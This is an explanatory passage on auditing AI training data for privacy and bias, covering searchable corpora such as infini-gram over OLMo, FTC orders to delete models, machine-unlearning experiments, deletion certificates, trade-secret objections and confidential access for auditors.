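
Auditors can search the training data of the OLMo models because their developer, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has published the data for every stage of training. The search system, called infini-gram, sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. In the sentence "I slept badly and I slept late", the two positions that begin with "I slept" end up next to each other, so the system can find and count them together. Because the list is sorted, the system can repeatedly halve the part it has to search. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, it needs only about 40 comparisons to find where the matches for a phrase begin.

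A client who suspected that her messages were in OLMo's corpus could search for a distinctive sentence and get an answer in seconds. An auditor who saw the model produce a patient's diagnosis could check whether the words appeared in the corpus and how often. In a bias audit, the auditor could search for slang that a quality filter might have removed.

But even with a complete corpus, an auditor can't always tell whether a text counts as a member. When Shi and colleagues used infini-gram to look for non-members of OLMo 2's corpus, every candidate from arXiv and from a collection of mathematical proofs and code overlapped with it too much. An auditor who finds half of a client's message in the corpus still has to decide whether the match is from her message, a quotation or a common phrase.

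Developers can't publish the most sensitive training corpora, because releasing a corpus of therapy messages, for example, would do far more harm than the model trained on it.

The table compares what each remedy, including destroying the model, does for the audits.

| Remedy | Memorization and leakage | Membership | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sources | Suggests public datasets to compare with outputs | Can supply non-members, if it gives a firm end date | Shows broad gaps, such as missing languages |
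| Dataset documentation | Shows which datasets contain sensitive records | Shows which periods and sources to check | Shows group sizes, labeling methods and removed data |
| Record identifiers | Link a leaked record to its source | Identify a person's records, if the source was recorded correctly | Allow counts by group, if someone recorded the groups |
| Searchable corpus | Confirms whether an output is in the corpus | Finds exact copies but can miss paraphrases | Lets an auditor read and count examples |
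| Destroying the model | Stops further leaks from that model | Removes evidence unless someone saves it first | Ends its use, but any replacement needs a new audit |

### Orders to destroy models

The FTC has ordered some companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and any model or algorithm developed even partly with users' photos.

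In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo paid $1.5 million over a weight-loss app for children. The FTC alleged that they had collected data from children under 13 without properly informing parents and getting their consent. The companies had to delete this data and destroy any algorithms they had developed from it.

To obey such an order, a company has to know which records the order covers and which models were trained on them. This was difficult for Kurbo, because hundreds of users had signed up as over 13 and later changed their birth dates to show they were younger. If Kurbo had trained a model on a copy of the data without the birth dates, it might not have been able to tell whether the order applied to that model.

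A deletion order can also raise questions about later models trained on the deleted model's outputs. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a regulator ordered a developer to destroy a model trained on stolen therapy messages after the developer had trained a newer model on that model's outputs. The newer model may never have processed the messages, but one could argue that it was built partly from them. A log of which model generated which data would at least show where the question arises.

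Destroying a model is easier to justify if one app's data was central to it. It would seem disproportionate for a general-purpose model trained on trillions of tokens that included a few hundred of the app's messages. A regulator might then prefer to have the developer remove the messages' influence and keep the model.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to change a model so that it behaves as if the developer had never trained it on certain records, known as the forget set. The surest way is to remove the records and retrain, but retraining a large model takes a huge amount of computation. Another exact method requires less. The developer divides the training data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model for the part that contains it. This method doesn't suit today's language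 models because developers usually train each one as a single model.

Developers of language models therefore rely on approximate methods, which train the existing model a little further. One method, negative preference optimization, makes the model less likely to produce the text in the forget set, which is the data to be unlearned. The developer has to supply the forget set for all these methods, and if the developer omits half of a client's messages, much of their influence will remain in the model.

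Xue tested whether OriginBlame's forget sets improve unlearning by fine-tuning a small model on questions and answers generated from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, then trying to make it forget three contributors' material. Before unlearning, the model's perplexity on text it was supposed to keep was 5.0 (lower is better). Unlearning with negative preference optimization raised this to between 6.3 and 7.0 with OriginBlame's forget sets, and to about 7.5 with random sets of the same size. Unlearning therefore damaged the rest of the model less when it used OriginBlame's sets, although Xue ran each experiment only once.

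The unlearning mostly failed, however. Given part of a prompt, the model could still reconstruct between 50% and 88% of the answers it was meant to forget, compared with 76% before unlearning. Xue suggests that other contributors' pages contained the same knowledge, or that the unlearning was too weak. A patient could face the first problem if a hospital removed her notes but left a letter in which someone else had summarized them.

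Unlearning may also make the deleted records easier to identify. A membership test on the forget sets had an AUC of 0.51 before unlearning and between 0.67 and 0.77 afterwards. Xue takes this as a sign that the model had memorized the records. But the test did barely better than chance before unlearning, so unlearning itself may have made the records stand out. If so, a stranger could use such a test to work out which patients had asked a company to delete their data.

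### Checking a certificate of deletion

Everalbum had to confirm its deletions in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. This is a serious deterrent to lying, but a company with poor records can swear falsely without knowing it. Clarifai's certificate that it had deleted OkCupid's photos also depended on the company knowing where all its copies were.

An outside auditor can't prove that no copy exists, but they can compare the deletion certificate with the company's logs to look for backups, shared folders and training runs that the company forgot to mention. If the company kept a tamper-evident log from before the dispute, the auditor can list every copy and model that should have been deleted. Without such a log, the auditor can check only the places the company thinks of.

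Testing a model after unlearning gives only weak evidence that the records are gone. If the model reproduces a client's message word for word, the unlearning failed, but if it doesn't, the model may still retain the message. The best test is to compare the model with one retrained without the records, but a developer who paid for that retraining wouldn't need unlearning. An app that had planted canaries, which are made-up records inserted so they can be detected later, could check whether the model still shows signs of having been trained on them.

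Deletion can also destroy the evidence an auditor would need later. A regulator could require the company to give an independent party hashes of the deleted records. If the company then trained a new model, the auditor could check its training data against the hashes without keeping anyone's messages. The check would find only exact copies, and someone with the hashes could guess the contents of very short records by hashing likely phrases.

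### Trade secrets and cost

Developers mainly object that disclosure helps their competitors. In its lawsuit, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect, and that the state is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. California answers that the law requires only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends free speech, supports the law, according to its page on *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

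The objection that disclosure would reveal trade secrets is reasonable for the exact mixture of data, which developers spend a lot of money working out. It is much weaker for whether a corpus contains patients' records, since that matters a great deal to the patients and would be of little use to a competitor. The objection also applies mainly to public disclosure, because an auditor can examine a secret without publishing it.

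A more practical concern is that tracking provenance slows data processing. OriginBlame slowed one common data-processing program by 2% to 19% on Wikipedia text and by up to 41% on computer code. It slowed another program by 4% at most. Xue's largest test used 712 million tokens, while GPT-6 Astra's corpus has over 10 trillion, at least 14,000 times as many, so the slowdown at that scale is uncertain. Still, data processing is normally a small part of the cost of training a large model, and some provenance takes almost no extra work to preserve. Common Crawl already stores each page's address and crawl date, so a developer only has to keep them. Rebuilding the history of old datasets would be far more expensive, and often impossible.

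### When the record itself is sensitive

A provenance record can expose the people it is supposed to protect. A developer that links every counselling message to its author creates a list of people who have been in therapy, which a thief could use even without the messages.

Xue recommends deleting the names and email addresses from OriginBlame's files, leaving only the hashed identifiers, and keeping an encrypted key elsewhere. This isn't enough, because anyone who knows a client's name and email address could still find her in those files, as Facebook did with BetterHelp's hashed addresses. Random identifiers would be safer, with the app keeping the only list that links them to clients. The developer could then delete a record at the app's request without learning whose it was.

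That arrangement depends on the app staying in business and keeping its list secure. A client also has to go through the app, which may have sold her messages. A regulator or another independent party could hold the list instead, but thieves would target it there too.

### Confidential access for auditors

Developers could avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and auditing by disclosing training data to auditors without publishing it. A developer could build a private search index of its corpus and let approved auditors use it on the developer's own computers. An auditor's client would supply a few distinctive sentences, and the auditor would tell only the client whether they were in the corpus. For a bias audit, the auditor could take away counts for each group but not the records themselves.

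Courts have already arranged similar access to training data. In a copyright case against OpenAI, lawyers for the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* searched the company's training data on computers that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased some of their results, apparently by accident. OpenAI disputed their account. Auditors would be better off with an independent copy of their queries and results.

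The auditor also has to know that the index covers the whole corpus. A developer could give a regulator a hash of the complete corpus before releasing a model, which would later show whether anyone had added or removed files. The hash wouldn't prove that the model trained on that corpus and nothing else. To test that, the auditor could pick a few short stretches of the training run at random, have the developer repeat them from saved copies of the model, and check that each result closely matches the next saved copy. The developer would need to keep those copies and the training data in its original order, so a regulator would have to require this before training begins.
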